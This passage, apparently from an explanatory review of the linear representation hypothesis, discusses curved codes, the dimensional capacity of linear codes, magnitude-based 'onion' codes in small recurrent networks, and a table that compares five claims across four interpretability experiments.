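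The hypothesis would fail if, for example, the state for radius r pointed in the direction (1, r). Moving from 1.0 to 1.1 would turn the state by 2.7 degrees, but moving from 3.9 to 4.0 would turn it by only 0.3 degrees, so equal steps in radius would be unequal steps along the curve. We could make the hypothesis hold by redefining the distance between radii to match those angles, so it's informative only if researchers choose the distance before they look at the states. Modell and colleagues use natural distances in their tests, such as the number of years between two dates or the angle between two hues on a colour wheel.

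### How much a linear code can store

A network has to store many quantities at once, and adding their contributions doesn't guarantee that a linear probe can separate them again. Garg and colleagues measured the gap between these two properties. Suppose a network represents m features as a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by its feature's value, and at most k features are nonzero at a time. Ignoring constants, the number of dimensions required is:

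| How later computation reads the features | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Any nonlinear method | k log(m/k) is enough |
| Linear probes | at least (k²/log k) log(m/k); k² log m is enough |

The number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, whether the features are read linearly or nonlinearly. But doubling the number of features that can be active together roughly doubles the dimensions needed for nonlinear reading and quadruples those needed for linear reading. Giving the linear probes a constant term and a nonlinear output function doesn't help much.

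The square comes from interference. If feature j has direction aⱼ and value zⱼ, the probe bᵢ for feature i returns

Σ zⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ).

Ideally, only the term for feature i would be nonzero. With k active features, each unwanted product must be below about ε/k to keep the total error below ε in the worst case. Products between random directions in d dimensions are typically around 1/√d, so d must be on the order of k²/ε². On typical inputs, positive and negative errors would partly cancel, so a number of dimensions proportional to k could be enough. The theorem therefore limits codes that must work for every combination of features, but a real network may tolerate errors on rare combinations.

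This suggests that curvature can have a drawback even when the code remains linear. A parameter on a curve in six dimensions counts as up to six features, all of which may be active at once. The extra coordinates make more functions of the parameter linearly readable, but they also increase the potential interference with other quantities. The size of that increase is unclear, because the theorem allows any combination of coordinates, while a curve contains only certain combinations.

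### Storing items by magnitude

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) present the clearest reported counterexample to linear readability in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. They trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), a common type of recurrent network, to read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and then repeat them. By the end of the reading phase, one hidden state had to hold the whole sequence.

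The smallest networks used the same direction for a symbol wherever it occurred, and marked its position by the size of its contribution. To see how this works, let symbol A be (1, 0) and symbol B be (0, 1), and let each position count for a tenth of the one before. The sequence A, B, B becomes

(1, 0) + 0.1 × (0, 1) + 0.01 × (0, 1) = (1, 0.11).

The largest contribution is A, so the network outputs A. It then receives A as its next input, which lets it subtract (1, 0), leaving (0, 0.11). Now B is largest, and subtracting 0.1 × (0, 1) leaves only the last B. Csordás and colleagues call these onion representations because the network peels off one layer at a time.

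No linear probe can read the third symbol from this code. For sequences of three symbols, the two coordinates add up to 1.11, so all eight states lie on a line. Their first coordinates, in order along the line, are 0, 0.01, 0.10, 0.11, 1.00, 1.01, 1.10 and 1.11. The third symbol alternates between B and A in this order, so no single threshold separates the A states from the B states.

Csordás and colleagues tested each account by editing the hidden state and checking whether the network repeated the edited sequence. For the linear accounts, they looked for a separate subspace for each position, or for each pair of neighbouring symbols, and replaced its contents with those from another sequence. For the magnitude account, they added the difference between two symbols' vectors, scaled according to the position. The table gives the percentage of edits that worked.

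| Edit | 48 units | 64 units | 128 units | 256 units | 512 units | 1,024 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace for each position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| Subspace for each neighbouring pair | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Scaled difference between symbols | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

In networks with 64 units, only the scaled edits worked, and their success rate fell to 21 per cent when the researchers switched off the learned dependence of the scale on position. The scaled edits also worked in large networks that had a separate subspace for each position, so the evidence that the small networks use a magnitude code instead also depends on the failure of the linear edits. The same search found linear subspaces in equally small networks trained without feeding each output back in, which is evidence that a poor search didn't cause that failure.

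The networks' gates, which control how much of each new input enters the state, fit the same explanation. In the 64-unit network, all the gates closed gradually, so later symbols contributed less, while in the 1,024-unit network, individual gates closed sharply at different positions. With a magnitude code, a small network has to distinguish only 30 directions instead of 270 combinations of symbol and position.

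The counterexample rules out linear readability but not additivity, since the state is still a sum with one contribution per position. The state counts as a linear representation by Garg and colleagues' definition, with "A in position 2" as a feature whose vector is a shorter copy of the vector for "A in position 1". It conflicts more directly with Olah's definition, under which making a contribution longer should strengthen a feature, because here it moves the symbol to an earlier position.

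In their survey, Lee and colleagues accept the result as a counterexample to the strong version of the hypothesis. How far the result extends is uncertain. Csordás and colleagues suspect that transformers could learn similar codes but did not test any, and they note that a magnitude code suits only items that the network needs in order or in reverse. A transformer can also attend to earlier tokens, so it has less need to store a sequence in one state. Storing a single latent parameter as a length along one direction is an ordinary linear code, and magnitude codes conflict with the strong hypothesis only when several items share the same directions.

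### Three positions on curved codes

Researchers who regard curved codes as linear have a good argument, because a radius on an arc or a weekday on a circle can have the addition and scaling properties that many common tools depend on. Yao and colleagues similarly note that a circle is compatible with a linear claim about a plane, because changing coordinates preserves planes as well as lines. In *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models*, Hong and colleagues interpret their curves this way. They describe the radius results as consistent with the hypothesis and as more nuanced evidence for it, since the parameter varies continuously "along the representation direction". That phrase fits the offsets, which lie along one direction, better than the radii, which support the flat-subspace claim.

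We can learn little from a flat subspace about which states the network produces, and this is the best argument for treating manifolds as the basic unit. Claude's curve of character counts lies in a six-dimensional space, but no count produces most of the points in that space. To predict the effect of steering, we need to know where the natural states are. Wurgaft and colleagues found that straight paths between weekdays skip the days in between. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati and colleagues found that a straight path between inferred means makes the predicted distribution too wide, and they conclude that "globally linear representations are often inadequate abstractions."

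Yet Sarfati and colleagues also say that the mean is "linearly represented" as a field, because a family of linear probes, one for each value, can read it. So the two camps can agree on how to read a parameter but disagree on how to change it. A line is a manifold, so the manifold view covers the offsets too. But a flexible curve can fit almost any set of average states, so tests on values left out of the fit matter.

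The case for suspending judgement is that whether the hypothesis holds depends on the layer, the labels and the range. Lee and colleagues' best example is a network trained on the board game Othello. Linear probes distinguished black pieces from white ones with only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy. When the labels were "mine" and "yours" instead, accuracy on the same network states reached 99 per cent at the fourth layer. Labels also matter for spacing. A network that stores the logarithm of a duration on an evenly spaced line satisfies the line claim for log duration but not for duration.

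The range of means tested matters because a short piece of any smooth curve is nearly straight. Suppose the states for means from 300 to 700 followed a quarter of a circle. The largest gap between the arc and the straight line joining its ends would be 21 per cent of that line's length. For means from 300 to 350, the gap would be only 2.5 per cent, so an experimenter who tested only that range could reasonably report a line, while one who tested the full range could report a curve.

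These dependencies are a good reason not to expect a verdict on the hypothesis as a whole. Experiments can still settle a specific claim about a particular layer and range, and they already have for several quantities.

### The five claims in four experiments

The table shows whether each of the five claims holds for offsets and radii in Hong and colleagues' small networks, for weekdays in pretrained models, and for the means that Llama-3.2-1B infers from lists of numbers. The entries for offsets apply only to offsets spaced 3 apart, because the network trained on 32 closely spaced offsets represented them as something like a helix.

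The parameter in each row is readable in a different way. Hong and colleagues report linear probes for offsets but not for radii, although radii that fall in order along a gentle curve are probably readable too. A weekday has no natural value on a number line, so the probe has to read a cosine and a sine. Sarfati and colleagues' probes classified states by which of nine means they belonged to, which is slightly different from predicting the mean as a number.

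Additivity is the least tested of the five, even though Olah's version of the hypothesis depends on it. The only entry comes from Sarfati and colleagues, who tried to predict states by adding the displacements for the mean and the standard deviation, but failed. Elsewhere, Yan and colleagues found that the contributions of the task and the current token add almost perfectly in the middle layers of small networks trained on dice and Markov chains. The same test would be easy to run on offsets by averaging the states for each combination of offset and latest input, then computing the four-state difference.

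| Quantity | Readable | Evenly spaced line | Flat subspace | Additive | Straight steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offsets, 3 apart | yes | yes | yes, one dimension | not tested | yes |
| Radii | probably | no, a bent curve | yes, mostly two dimensions | not tested | roughly; the radius is closer to the target than to either end |
| Weekdays | yes, as a cosine and a sine | no, a loop | yes, two dimensions carry most of what later layers use | not tested | no, the output skips days |
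| Inferred means | yes, for nine separate values | no, a curve | unclear | apparently not, with the standard deviation | partly; the mean moves but the distribution widens |
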